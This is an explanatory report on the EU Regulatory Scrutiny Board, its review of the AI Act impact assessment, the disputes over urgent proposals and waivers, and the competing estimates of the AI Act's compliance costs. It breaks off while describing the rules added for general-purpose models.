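# The EU Regulatory Scrutiny Board and its review of the AI Act impact assessment

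## What is the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, and when does it review a proposal?

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board is a nine-member panel inside the European Commission, the executive of the European Union. It checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, the reports that set out a problem, compare policy options and estimate their effects before the Commission proposes a law. In principle, only the Commission can propose EU laws, so the Board's review comes before the European Parliament or the Council (where national governments sit) has a text to work on. A negative opinion can hold a proposal back. In December 2020 the Board rejected the draft assessment for the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It approved a revised draft in March 2021 but had doubts about the cost figures.

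Board members judge the evidence and reasoning behind a proposed law. They do not decide whether the law is a good idea, which is up to the College of Commissioners, the politicians who lead the Commission and adopt its proposals.

### Origin and members

The Commission created the Board in 2015, when it updated its Better Regulation rules, the internal guidelines departments follow when preparing laws. The Board replaced the Impact Assessment Board, a panel of senior officials who reviewed assessments alongside their ordinary jobs. Today's members work only for the Board. According to the European Commission, they are a chair who is a director-general (the highest civil-service rank), four senior Commission officials and four outside experts. Each serves a single three-year term, which the Commission can extend by up to a year in exceptional circumstances. Members take no instructions from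 the departments whose work they review, though the Board is part of the Commission and reports to its President.

The Board was smaller when it reviewed the AI Act assessment, as the President added two seats only in December 2022, according to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Annual Report 2022* (2023). The Board also had vacancies in late 2020. In the foreword to its *Annual Report 2020*, the chair, Veronica Gaffey, expected two more appointments during 2021. A year before the late-2020 vacancies, the Board had so few members that it lost its voting quorum for three months.

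### From draft to adoption

Under the Commission's working methods, any initiative likely to have significant economic, social or environmental impacts should come with an impact assessment. The Board says a sound assessment explains the problem, why the EU needs to act rather than each country alone, what the options are, and the costs and benefits of each. It also needs a defensible method, data and a record of consultation. The analysis should be more detailed when the likely impacts are greater.

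The lead department, the Directorate-General responsible for the proposal, writes the draft. Early on, it can ask the Board for an "upstream meeting", where it presents its outline of the problem and options and its plans for studies and public consultation. The Board's advice at this stage is informal, and the department still has time to change its method.

The formal review starts when the department submits a full draft, normally four weeks before a Board meeting. Every member reads the whole document, and together they write a checklist of its weaknesses. The department receives the checklist three working days before the meeting and may answer in writing. The meeting takes about an hour per file. The members then agree on a verdict among themselves, and the department usually has the opinion by the end of that week.

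A positive opinion means that the draft meets the standard and any comments are advisory. A positive opinion with reservations lets the file go ahead once the lead department has corrected the weaknesses the Board listed. The Board does not review the draft again in this case, so the thoroughness of the corrections depends largely on the department. A negative opinion means that the draft needs substantial revision and a second review by the Board.

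Once the Board gives a positive opinion, with or without reservations, the lead department can open the inter-service consultation, in which other Commission departments comment on the draft law. The file then goes to the Commissioners, with the impact assessment and the Board's opinion attached. The public sees none of this until the Commissioners have adopted the proposal. The Board says the delay protects frank discussion inside the Commission, but it means the public learns of a rejection only after the Commission has committed itself to the law.

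After two negative opinions from the Board, a politician decides whether the proposal can still go to the Commissioners. The Commission's page on the Board still gives this role to the Vice-President for Inter-institutional Relations and Foresight, a title from the 2019–2024 Commission. In 2020 the holder of that post also approved exemptions from impact assessment. That power now belongs to Valdis Dombrovskis, Commissioner for Economy and Productivity and for Implementation and Simplification. The power to decide on twice-rejected proposals has presumably passed to him as well, since both powers came with responsibility for better regulation.

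### How common is a rejection?

In 2020 the Board rejected 19 of the 41 first drafts it reviewed, or 46%. A department submitting an assessment that year faced close to even odds, so the AI Act's rejection was nothing out of the ordinary. The Board's figures for 2016 to 2022 are these:

| Year | First drafts reviewed | Negative first opinions | Share | Second negative opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
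| 2016 | 60 | 25 | 42% | 2 |
| 2017 | 53 | 23 | 43% | 1 |
| 2018 | 76 | 21 | 28% | 1 |
| 2019 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2020 | 41 | 19 | 46% | 1 |
| 2021 | 83 | 31 | 37% | 4 |
| 2022 | 70 | 24 | 34% | 0 |

Over the seven years, the Board rejected 144 of the 384 drafts it reviewed for the first time, a little more than a third. It rejected only nine drafts a second time, although some of those rejected in 2022 had not yet come back when it compiled the table. The only second rejection in 2020 concerned a proposal on pay transparency between men and women. The Board made an exception and read a third version, which it approved at the start of 2021.

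Rejected drafts usually receive a conditional pass when they are resubmitted. Departments resubmitted 15 of the rejected drafts before the end of 2020, of which 12 received a positive opinion with reservations and two a plain positive opinion. Departments had promised results in the new Commission's first year, and the Board was uneasy that some resubmitted their drafts quickly when more analysis would have helped.

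The Board reviewed 50 assessments in 2023, according to its *Annual Report 2023*, but only three in 2024, when European elections and the change of Commission slowed new legislation. Three assessments are too few to calculate a meaningful rejection rate.

### Does the Board lean towards business?

LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns for transparency in lobbying, argued in 2023 that the Board gives more weight to business costs than to benefits that are hard to count. Firms can put a price on paperwork and testing, but nobody can reliably price an act of discrimination that was prevented, so a reviewer who keeps asking for numbers will tend to get them only for the costs. Corporate Europe Observatory, another lobbying watchdog, took a related complaint to the European Ombudsman in March 2023. The European Commission summarised it as concerning the Board's composition and its contacts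 with interest representatives, notably in connection with a draft directive on corporate sustainability.

The Commission says the Board has no political preferences, cannot question a proposal's objectives, and judges each file only against the Better Regulation guidelines, which call for a balance of economic, social and environmental impacts. Under the Board's 2020 mandate, members may not discuss individual files with the stakeholders directly concerned. That year the Board also extended the list of impacts it tracks to cover all fundamental rights.

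These answers are decent on independence but weaker on the substance of the complaint, because a panel can stay out of politics and still press hardest for the kind of evidence that is available for costs. The December 2022 decision that enlarged the Board also required it to look harder at competitiveness, which probably did not reassure the critics.

### Urgent proposals

Many proposals never reach the Board. The Commission may skip an impact assessment for reasons of "political urgency", confidentiality or security. It must then publish an analytical document within three months of adopting the proposal. This is a shorter staff paper with the evidence and cost estimates, and the Board does not review it.

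The Council of the European Union's *Handling of impact assessments within the Council* (2026) counts 116 proposals in 2025 under the ordinary legislative procedure, the standard route for EU laws. Of these, 43 had a staff document in place of an impact assessment, 38 had an impact assessment and 35 had neither. The share with an impact assessment was 33%, compared with an average of 47% since 2014. Some proposals don't need an assessment because they are purely technical or leave no real choice of options. But the Commission attributed the high number of staff documents to its simplification packages, which it regarded as politically urgent. One of these packages, the Digital Omnibus, amends the AI Act.

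By then, civil society groups had complained about three earlier cases to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. One was the first "Omnibus" package of February 2025, which cut back companies' sustainability duties. The others were a pair of 2023 proposals on migrant smuggling and a change to farm policy that followed the farmers' protests of early 2024. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025), dated 25 November, upheld much of the criticism.

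The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found that the Commission had never defined urgency. It had applied the term to street protests, shifts in migration and its own political priorities, a reading so broad that "any situation could in principle be considered 'urgent'" if its leaders chose. For the Omnibus, the Commission could produce only an email that gave no reasons, and for the other two cases it had no written record of a decision to waive the assessment. In the farm case, Parliament and the Council passed the law within two months of the proposal, and the analytical document came out more than nine months after the proposal. Other departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the Omnibus draft. Anjinho concluded that together these failings amounted to maladministration.

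The European Commission replied in February 2026 that its better regulation framework "is not legally binding" and that departments must apply it proportionately. It maintained that it had objective reasons for haste in all three cases. Anjinho had already addressed the first point in her recommendation, noting that EU courts have held that an authority that publishes rules for its own conduct limits its discretion and needs good reasons to depart from them.

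### The April 2026 reform

On 28 April 2026 the European Commission set out its changes in a policy paper, *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (COM(2026) 380). The paper lists four things to consider before calling a proposal urgent: an actual or expected shock or crisis, the consequences of not acting at once, legal deadlines, and a "political context creating a need for urgent action". It took effect immediately, but the Commission is applying it in stages until the guidelines have been revised.

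Under the reform, major proposals still get one of the three verdicts, but the Board will issue only recommendations on "targeted" initiatives, which adjust an existing law without significantly altering its objectives. It will also issue only recommendations on urgent proposals with significant expected impacts, for which the Commission will prepare an assessment "where feasible". Recommendations contain no verdict, so they do not oblige a department to submit a better draft. The change increases scrutiny of proposals that used to bypass the Board, but removes the Board's power to stop proposals that would once have needed a positive opinion.

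An opinion of May 2026 on a tax omnibus looks like an early example. It is labelled "Not qualified", which probably means it carries none of the three verdicts, since the Commission's paper calls opinions that carry one "qualified opinions". The label does not show whether the file counted as targeted or as urgent.

In the most acute cases, the Commissioner responsible for better regulation can waive even these steps. The Commission must then publish a staff document with the proposal or, under an existing deadline, within three months of adopting it. A new rule requires this document to at least define the problem, describe the chosen approach, and set out the key impacts, with a cost-benefit analysis and a check against the EU's climate goals. The Commission must also record each waiver and explain it in the memorandum that accompanies the proposal.

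The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (23 June 2026) closed the three cases but left open whether the reform would work. The Ombudsman, Anjinho, called the "political context" criterion too vague and saw a continuing risk that urgent law-making could become the norm. She also noted that the Commission's record-keeping promises seemed to cover only waivers that departments request, although in the cases she had examined the instruction had come from above. Three months may also be too long if Parliament and the Council can finish a law in two.

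The groups that had brought the complaints went further, asking that urgency be limited to situations such as natural disasters and public health emergencies, and that simplification be ruled out as a ground. They also objected that Dombrovskis grants the waivers and that nobody replaces him when the proposal falls within his own portfolio. In *By invitation only*, a study for Transparency International EU, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) likewise criticise leaving exemptions from consultation to a single Commissioner, and warn that the methods of the first Omnibus could become standard practice. The Good Lobby, a civil society organisation, objects that documenting a shortcut afterwards does nothing to prevent it.

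Some of the criticism comes from within the EU's institutions. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which represents employers, workers and civil society, debated the plans with Dombrovskis on 23 September. It backed simpler rules but called for stronger evidence, clearer safeguards and more democratic scrutiny (EESC, *Better regulation does not mean deregulation*, 2026).

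## Why did the Board reject the first AI Act assessment, and what changed before it approved the second?

The Board rejected the November 2020 draft mainly because its analysis had gaps. The lead department had not made clear how the AI Act would work alongside planned liability rules. It had described its policy options mostly by their legal form, and it had not shown whether the costs would keep small firms out of the market. The published assessment covers liability and the options at length, but the cost figures were still a problem when the Board approved the revised draft.

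The lead department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, submitted the draft on 18 November 2020. The Board discussed it on 16 December and gave a negative opinion. The department resubmitted the draft on 23 February 2021, and the Board reviewed it without a meeting and gave a positive opinion. Both opinions are in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), document SEC(2021) 167, dated 22 March 2021. The Commission published the proposed law on 21 April.

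The European Commission's web page *Impact Assessment of the Regulation on Artificial intelligence* (2021) offers the final report, an annex and a summary, but not the November draft. Any account of what changed is therefore an inference from the Board's complaints and the final text. Some passages that look like responses to the Board may already have been in the draft.

### The objections of December 2020

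Safety rules set conditions that a product must meet before it goes on sale, while liability rules decide who pays if it causes harm. The prospect of paying damages also gives firms a reason to be careful, so how much checking is worthwhile before a sale depends partly on how tough the liability rules will be. The Board wanted the department to explain which problems each set of rules would solve and to justify the split. It also asked whether the cost of complying with the AI Act affected the best balance between them.

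The Board found that the draft gave too little detail about the content of the policy options. If politicians know only that a law will be a binding regulation, they know almost nothing about which uses of AI it would ban or what firms would have to do. The Board asked for a "firm justification" of the four practices the department proposed to prohibit, and for a clear definition and list of high-risk systems, supported by evidence. It also asked for alternatives to the bans, the list and the obligations on firms, since these were the choices politicians would make.

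The Board's complaint about costs focused on fixed costs, which are the same however many copies of a system a firm sells. The Board could not tell how large these costs would be for the systems the law would regulate.

The Board also asked how anyone could reliably identify high-risk AI systems, since the department had argued that AI systems are complex, unpredictable and constantly adapting. It asked how a changing list of high-risk systems could give firms legal certainty. It wanted lessons from the United States, China and South Korea, a more balanced account of the consultation that included minority views, and indicators for judging whether the law had succeeded. The Board acknowledged that the department had promised some changes before the meeting, but did not consider those promises enough to approve the assessment.

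### Five options

In the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the department compares five options with a baseline of no general EU law on AI.

| Option | Rules | Who checks | Commission's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label | Requirements only for providers that join | The provider, then a national authority | No legal certainty for firms |
| 2. Sector-by-sector rules | Separate laws for particular uses, including some bans | Depends on each law | Cost-effective but inconsistent across sectors |
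| 3. One law for high-risk AI | Bans, mandatory requirements for high-risk systems, disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes | An outside body for AI in certain products and for remote biometric identification; otherwise mainly the provider | Cost-effective and well targeted |
| 3+. Option 3 with codes of conduct | As Option 3, with voluntary codes for other systems | As Option 3, with self-assessment under the codes | Preferred |
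| 4. One law for all AI | Option 3's requirements for every system | As Option 3 | Disproportionate |

The department sets out each option's scope, requirements, obligations on providers and users, checks before and after a system reaches the market, and responsible authorities. It also links individual measures to six numbered problems, from safety risks to the fragmentation of the single market. The Board had complained that the options lacked content and that the draft did not connect them to the problems, so the department probably revised this part the most.

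### The case for Option 3+

Option 3+ differs from Option 3 only in its voluntary codes of conduct. A firm that falsely claimed to follow a code would commit an unfair commercial practice, but the Commission would neither approve nor enforce the codes. The Commission judged the codes cost-effective because they were voluntary. It expected following a code to cost a firm at most as much as complying with the rules for high-risk systems, and probably less.

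Option 4 was easy to dismiss. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimates that 5% to 15% of AI applications are high-risk, so Option 4 would have put the same obligations on roughly seven to twenty times as many systems, and national authorities would have had to supervise them all. The Commission saw little benefit in this, because most of the additional systems, such as industrial applications, do not depend on public trust.

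Option 2 was the main alternative to Option 3. The Commission accepted that Option 2 would have low total costs and would impose burdens only where a concrete problem had arisen or was foreseeable. It called the option cost-effective and proportionate. But it objected that each law might define AI differently, and that a single system could fall under several laws with conflicting requirements. It also objected that amending so many laws could take a long time, and that legislators would tend to act only once concerns had emerged. Option 3 would give every sector one definition and one set of requirements from the start.

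This is a reasonable case, but much of it follows from how the department designed Option 2. The department assumed that sectoral laws would share no definition of AI and that the authorities enforcing them would have no forum for cooperation. None of the five options was a sectoral approach with a common definition and a coordinating body, which would have been a stronger alternative. The efficiency comparison also contains no figures. It describes the total costs of both Option 2 and Option 3 as low, so a reader cannot tell which would be cheaper.

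The department did consider one hybrid with political support, which combined Option 3 with a voluntary label for lower-risk systems. The Council and representatives of ministries in 14 member states had asked for a label, and the European Parliament had envisaged one. In the public consultation, 50.5% of respondents thought a label would be useful or very useful, while 34% disagreed with the approach. The Commission preferred codes of conduct because a label might be too costly for small firms and might be confused with the CE mark, which high-risk systems would carry. A label would also require standards for a very large number of systems.

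### How the department chose the prohibited practices

The published report proposes banning AI that manipulates people through subliminal techniques, AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, general-purpose social scoring by public authorities, and certain uses of remote biometric identification in public spaces, such as facial recognition of passers-by. These are presumably the four practices the Board meant.

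The department would ban manipulation and exploitation only where they distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. It points to growing evidence that algorithms can influence choices without people noticing. It defines social scoring as large-scale ratings of people's trustworthiness that lead to worse treatment in unrelated areas of life. It cites China's social credit plans, the Gladsaxe system in Denmark and SyRI in the Netherlands as examples of scoring with discriminatory or disproportionate effects. More than 60 non-governmental organisations had asked for a ban, and the Commission's own expert group had recommended one.

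It also names practices it decided not to ban:

- **Profiling and micro-targeting of voters and consumers.** The Commission considered that data protection and consumer law, together with its proposed Digital Services Act, already dealt with these.
- **Predictive policing, individual risk assessments in criminal law, and AI for allocating benefits or controlling borders.** The Commission argued that such systems could be useful if they were accurate, transparent and under human oversight.
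- **All remote biometric identification in public spaces.** A complete ban would have ruled out uses the Commission thought justified, such as responding to an imminent terrorist threat. It also rejected the opposite course of applying only the ordinary high-risk requirements, because that would leave too much room for arbitrary use.

These are real alternatives, and for facial recognition the department considers both a stricter and a looser rule. But the Board had asked on what basis the department selected the four practices, and in the options chapter the department gives a separate argument for each, with no common test for deciding which practices to prohibit. Its argument for allowing predictive policing, that safeguards can make a risky tool acceptable, would apply just as well to some of the biometric uses it wanted to prohibit.

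### How it drew up the high-risk list

The department has a method for identifying high-risk systems. An AI system that serves as a safety component of a product is high-risk if existing law already requires an outside body to assess the product. For all other AI systems, the department applies ten criteria, including how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether those people can opt out, whether they are in a vulnerable position, and whether the outcome is reversible.

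The department began with 132 uses of AI from a draft report by two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, and added uses from the European Parliament, the public consultation and other sources. The list, in an annex, covers areas such as recruitment, access to education, creditworthiness, social benefits, policing and migration. Parliament had wanted a longer list. The European Commission left out algorithmic trading because financial law already covered it, and military AI because it belonged to foreign and security policy. It also left out brokering, taxation and emissions control. It said that existing law covered these sufficiently and that it had too little evidence of harm from AI in them.

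The Commission also considered other ways to decide which AI systems were high-risk. Parliament and an earlier Commission policy paper had proposed naming high-risk sectors first and then high-risk uses within them. The Commission objected that whole sectors are too broad a category, since a court, for example, may use AI merely to manage documents. It also considered letting each provider judge its own system against general criteria. It conceded that this might catch dangerous uses that its own list missed, but rejected the idea because firms would not know whether the law applied to them and would have to pay to find out.

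This answer is much fuller than the one on prohibited practices. Its weak point is the evidence, and the department acknowledges that "robust and representative evidence for harms inflicted by the use of AI is scarce". The criteria make the judgements more orderly, but they cannot replace data on how often a recruitment tool or a credit-scoring system harms someone.

In response to the Board's worry about a changing list, the department specified that the Commission could amend the list only within limits set by the law, after an impact assessment and broad consultation, and with time for firms to adapt. For systems that keep learning after sale, the provider would describe the expected changes in advance, and only substantial changes outside that plan would trigger a new conformity assessment. The department noted that this approach was in line with a 2019 discussion paper by the US Food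 and Drug Administration on medical software.

A table in the published report lists eleven such design choices with the alternatives the department discarded. The later comparison of efficiency, coherence and proportionality covers only the five main options, not these alternatives. The department gave reasons for rejecting them, but usually in a paragraph or less, and it did not estimate what a longer list of bans or a shorter list of high-risk systems would cost or prevent.

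### Alternatives to the obligations

The Board had also asked for alternative requirements for firms. In the published report, the European Commission considered requiring an outside assessment for every high-risk system or for none, and settled on a mixture. AI in products that already go through third-party checks would be assessed as part of those checks, while providers of most other high-risk systems would check their own compliance. The Commission argued that auditing expertise for AI was only starting to develop, and that national authorities could investigate systems after they reached the market.

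The Commission also rejected a separate fundamental rights impact assessment, which the Council of Europe and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency had recommended. Users of high-risk systems would normally have to carry out a data protection impact assessment anyway, and the Commission thought this "could be interpreted broadly" enough to cover other rights. But an assessment designed for risks from personal data is not an obvious place to examine rights such as the right to a fair trial.

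### Liability and existing safety law

The published report clearly explains how the AI Act was planned to work with new liability rules, due in late 2021 or early 2022. The Act would reduce the risk of harm in advance, and the liability rules would compensate people when harm occurred. Courts would take compliance with the Act into account when deciding who was liable. The Commission maintained that legal certainty and a single market for trustworthy AI required both.

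The department also specifies how the AI Act would fit with product safety law. A manufacturer of industrial machinery would use the conformity assessment the machine already needed to show that an AI safety component met the Act's requirements. The revised machinery law would cover whether the component worked safely in the machine as a whole. The new requirements would not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but legislators would take them into account when updating the rules for those sectors.

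The Board had also asked for a justification of the balance between the AI Act's requirements and liability rules, and the answer on this point is thinner. The liability rules were still "under reflection". The possibilities included making operators of some AI systems pay for harm without proof of fault, perhaps with compulsory insurance, but the Commission had not chosen among them. It said the decision to propose the AI Act first was taken "at political level", for clarity and certainty. In comparing the options, the department found all five consistent with the liability initiative, so liability did not help it choose between them. The chapter on the preferred option describes liability as a complement to the AI Act and does not discuss whether tougher liability could justify lighter requirements.

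### Consultation, testing and measures of success

Boxes throughout the options chapter break down consultation responses by group. Small firms favoured limiting mandatory requirements to high-risk systems by 51% to 21%, whereas more civil society organisations opposed the limit than supported it. On facial recognition and similar systems, 28% of all respondents wanted a general ban in public spaces, as did 55.4% of the individual citizens who replied. The boxes make minority views easy to find, but the department gives them less weight in its argument, where it attributes the call for a complete ban to "some civil society organisations".

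The department also says more about regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new systems under an authority's supervision. Tests would follow a plan and last for a limited time, and the authority would suspend them if it found a serious risk that the firm could not fix. Small firms would have priority access. But taking part would not exempt firms from the law, so the relief would mostly be guidance on how to comply.

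The Board had asked broadly what other countries had learned about trust, uptake, data availability and liability. The options chapter draws on foreign experience mainly for regulatory techniques, such as the American approach to medical software that changes over time and the algorithmic impact assessments of Canada and the United States.

The European Commission describes success in ambitious terms, as European AI that neither violates fundamental rights nor physically harms anyone. It lists provisional indicators, including serious incidents, investment in AI, the share of small firms using it, public trust, product recalls and the number of national laws that might fragment the market. A 2020 survey of firms provides a baseline for uptake, and the Commission promised an evaluation five years after the law became applicable.

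None of the indicators has a target, and some would be hard to interpret. The department treats recalls and withdrawals as a negative sign for enforcement, but a rise could equally mean that authorities had started to catch unsafe systems. The number of reported incidents would also be ambiguous, because it depends on how diligently providers report them.

### The fault that remained

In March 2021 the Board noted "substantial changes and significant improvements", particularly in the content of the options and the links with other initiatives. It gave the second draft a plain positive verdict, a better result than most resubmitted drafts had achieved in 2020. Comments on such a verdict are normally advisory, but the Board wrote that the department "must take these recommendations into account" before consulting the rest of the Commission. The Commission published the proposal only thirty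 days after the date on the opinions.

The Board's remaining criticism was about costs. The revised draft put compliance costs at several thousand euros per application, but the Board found that the department had neither clearly justified these figures nor given their sources. It asked for the method and sources in an annex, and for a detailed explanation of where and why the figures differed from those in the study the European Commission had ordered, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It also wanted the department to weigh the planned help for small firms against the fixed costs they would face. The Board found it difficult to judge whether those costs could shut small firms and new entrants out of the market, much the same doubt it had raised in December.

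## How were the AI Act's costs estimated, and which of its rules were never assessed?

The Commission estimated that the AI Act would cost firms €100–500 million in 2025, plus about €100 million for outside checks. The consultants who supplied its figures estimated up to €1.45 billion for the same year. Most of the gap arises because they counted different costs. Neither estimate covers the rules on general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, because Parliament and the Council added those rules later.

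### The price of one system

CEPS, a Brussels think tank, wrote the supporting study for the European Commission with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The team imagined an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. It listed the tasks each legal requirement would create, took the time for each task from a German government reference table, and priced that time at €32 an hour. It then added the cost of outside purchases and extra staff. For robustness and accuracy, for example, it counted 4,750 minutes of work (€2,533), €5,000 of security testing and €3,200 for part of a data scientist's salary.

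| Requirement | Cost per system | Treatment in the Commission's total |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Counted |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 | Counted |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Counted |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left out as normal business practice |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Left out as a cost to the user |
| All five | €29,277 | |

The hourly wage of €32 is a weak point, as most of the experts at the team's workshop thought it too low for AI specialists. The data and information costs consist entirely of labour, so doubling the wage would double them. The team also left out external legal advice, which can cost €250 to €1,600 an hour and which companies considered an important part of the cost.

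### From one system to the whole economy

The costs of the three requirements that the European Commission counted add up to €10,780. The Commission then deducted about a third for work that firms would do even without the law, which it called the business-as-usual factor. This left €6,000–7,000 per system.

The Commission calls this 4–5% of the €170,000 development cost, but it is 3.5–4.1%. It applied the 4–5% to a forecast of €65 billion of AI investment in the EU in 2025, which gives about €3 billion if the law covered every system. It then assumed that 5–15% of systems would be high-risk, and arrived at €100–500 million. With the correct percentages, the upper figure would be about €400 million. The error made the law look more expensive, as did the investment forecast, which was the top of a range that started at €30 billion.

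Conformity assessment is an additional cost. The Commission expected an outside body to spend one to two and a half days reviewing a system's documentation, at a cost of €3,000–7,500. Only some high-risk systems would need this review, so the Commission assumed it would apply to 5% of all AI systems and estimated a total of about €100 million. The CEPS team also counted €10,000–30,000 per product for the firm's own work on the paperwork. The Commission does not include that work in this estimate, though some of it probably overlaps with the documentation cost in the table.

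### Why the Commission left out two requirements

The European Commission gave reasons for leaving out the two largest items. Firms already have to make sure their products work, so it expected robustness to cost extra only for those "not following standard business procedures". Human oversight is mostly a running cost for the user, which the Commission estimated at €5,000–8,000 a year.

These reasons justify listing the two costs separately, but both still belong in the total. An employer who pays someone to supervise a recruitment tool bears a cost of the law, just as the tool's developer does. The robustness estimate also covers deliberate attacks on the system and tests by outside security experts, which many firms would not otherwise buy.

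A bigger problem is that the deduction for business as usual depends largely on assumed learning. The CEPS team ranked 17 sectors by how heavily they used data, then assumed that IT, the best prepared, would save half its compliance costs and that the other sectors would quickly catch up. If preparedness stays constant, the average saving is 9%. With several years of assumed learning, it reaches 36% by 2025, which reduces the cost of a system from €29,277 to €18,629. The lower figure is 11% of the system's development cost.

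That saving is €10,648, almost exactly the cost of robustness. By treating robustness as business as usual, the Commission had already deducted about as much as the CEPS team deducted in total. It then took another third off the cost of the remaining requirements, which looks like double counting. Without the second deduction, the Commission's method would give roughly €200–620 million.

In its second opinion, the Board asked the Commission to explain where and why its figures differed from the supporting study's. The Commission did so only in part. It named the study, described the cost model and explained the two omissions. But in its calculation it did not compare its result with the CEPS team's 17% (before the deduction) or 11% (after it), or explain why a deduction calculated for all five requirements should apply in full to three of them.

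The totals also differ. The European Commission's supporting study estimated compliance costs of €347–726 million in 2025, assuming 10% of systems were high-risk. Its total of €1.45 billion adds the cost of an outside examination of every regulated system to the upper figure. The Commission had a sound reason to estimate lower examination costs, since its proposal let most providers check their own systems.

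### Small firms

The European Commission concludes that the requirements "would not create a barrier to market entry for SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises). A page later, it accepts that the planned help would not fully offset the costs, and that some small firms might be discouraged from entering certain high-risk markets. The number would depend on competition and the technology. The Board had wanted the Commission to weigh the help against the fixed costs, but the Commission said it could not value the help accurately.

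Its own figures suggest the worry was reasonable. The average small or medium-sized firm adds €174,000 of value a year, and the average micro-enterprise, with fewer than ten employees, adds €69,000. Compliance at €6,000–7,000 per system would take about 4% of that value for the average small or medium-sized firm and 9–10% for the average micro-enterprise. A €170,000 system is also out of proportion for a micro-enterprise, so such firms presumably build cheaper ones, for which the fixed costs would be a larger share of the price.

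The largest potential cost is a quality management system, the internal procedures and records a firm uses to control how it develops its products. The European Commission's supporting study estimated that a firm with 50 employees and no such system would pay €216,000–319,000 in the first year to set one up and bring one product to market. A firm that only had to upgrade its existing system would pay €159,000–202,000. These figures rest largely on the experience of one specialist in medical software at Philips, although six of the eleven people who answered a survey at the workshop found his estimates the most realistic.

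The Commission assumed that firms facing outside checks already had quality management systems. But its proposal required every provider of a high-risk system to have one, including providers that would check their own compliance. A start-up selling recruitment software would need one, for example, and the Commission's total leaves out that cost.

A study on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform also estimated six-figure costs for a model small firm: €301,200 in one scenario and €229,444 with access to EU support facilities. On those numbers, the support cuts the firm's costs by about a quarter.

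### The €31 billion estimate

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry American think tank, published a much higher estimate by its analyst Benjamin Mueller, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. Mueller also predicted that the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20% and cost a small business up to €400,000 for one high-risk product.

Both figures come from the supporting study. The CEPS team calculated what compliance would cost if the law covered every AI system in the EU and firms were not already doing any of the required work. Its upper estimates for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion. The €400,000 is the highest cost of setting up a quality management system and certifying one product (€330,050) plus a year's maintenance (€71,400). That sum was for a firm with 100 employees, but Mueller applied it to one with a turnover of €10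 million.

The researchers replied in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the law's main obligations applied only to high-risk systems, and that most firms already did some of the required work. After correcting for both, they estimated that the law would cost at most €2.4 billion over the same five years. They conceded that other researchers could fairly dispute the costs per system and the assumption that 10% of systems are high-risk.

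Mueller defended his €31 billion figure to Tech Monitor by arguing that the high-risk sectors make up as much as 35% of the European economy. The Commission answered that the law covers only particular uses within those sectors. In education, for instance, it covers AI that assesses students or decides admissions, but not all the software a school uses. Even if the 35% were right, Mueller's method would give about €11 billion.

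Mueller had a better case on the cost of quality management. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said they had left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already had the procedures. Mueller objected that this would favour established firms over new ones. In *More Than Meets The AI* (2021), Barczentewicz and Mueller added that a calculation based on existing companies leaves out those that never start. They also complained that the proposal defined AI so broadly that a spreadsheet macro checking whether a pupil lives in a school's catchment area would count as high-risk. The final law has a narrower definition that excludes such simple software.

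Meeri Haataja, who runs a Finnish AI company, and Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, criticised both sides. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, they pointed out that the Commission had excluded some of the supporting study's costs, so readers had to treat the study and the impact assessment as separate sources. The Center had apparently missed this. In *Reflections on the EU's AI Act* (2022), Haataja and Bryson found most of the Commission's estimates reasonable and consistent with their own experience, but warned that costs could become disproportionate if legislators required outside checks for more systems.

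### How many systems are high-risk?

The Commission's total depends heavily on its assumption that 5–15% of systems are high-risk, for which it offers almost no evidence. It reasoned that the share should be small because the category covered "exceptional circumstances". The CEPS team also assumed its figure of 10%, and acknowledged that nobody knew the real one.

In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, assessed 106 business uses of AI against the draft law. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and it could not tell for the other 40%. The high-risk share of its sample was therefore between 18% and 58%. Applying that range to the Commission's figure of €3 billion for all systems gives a cost of roughly €540 million to €1.7 billion.

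The sample was not representative of the market, so these totals are only a rough test. The final law also lets providers exempt some listed systems, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, which should reduce the share. But even the lowest figure is above the Commission's range, and firms in the large unclear group would have to pay for legal advice to find out whether the rules applied to them.

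Cost estimates still differ. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, published in The Parliament Magazine in March 2026, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, an industry group, put the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year. Perhaps by coincidence, the impact assessment's supporting study gives the same figure as its upper estimate of the worldwide cost in 2025, compared with €726 million for the EU.

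### What Parliament and the Council added

The law adopted in 2024 contains several major provisions that were not in the Commission's preferred option, and the Commission's cost estimate does not cover any of them.

The Council introduced rules for general-purpose AI models in its negotiating position of December 2022, and Parliament added its own in June 2023. The Act's final text requires developers to document their models, give information to firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

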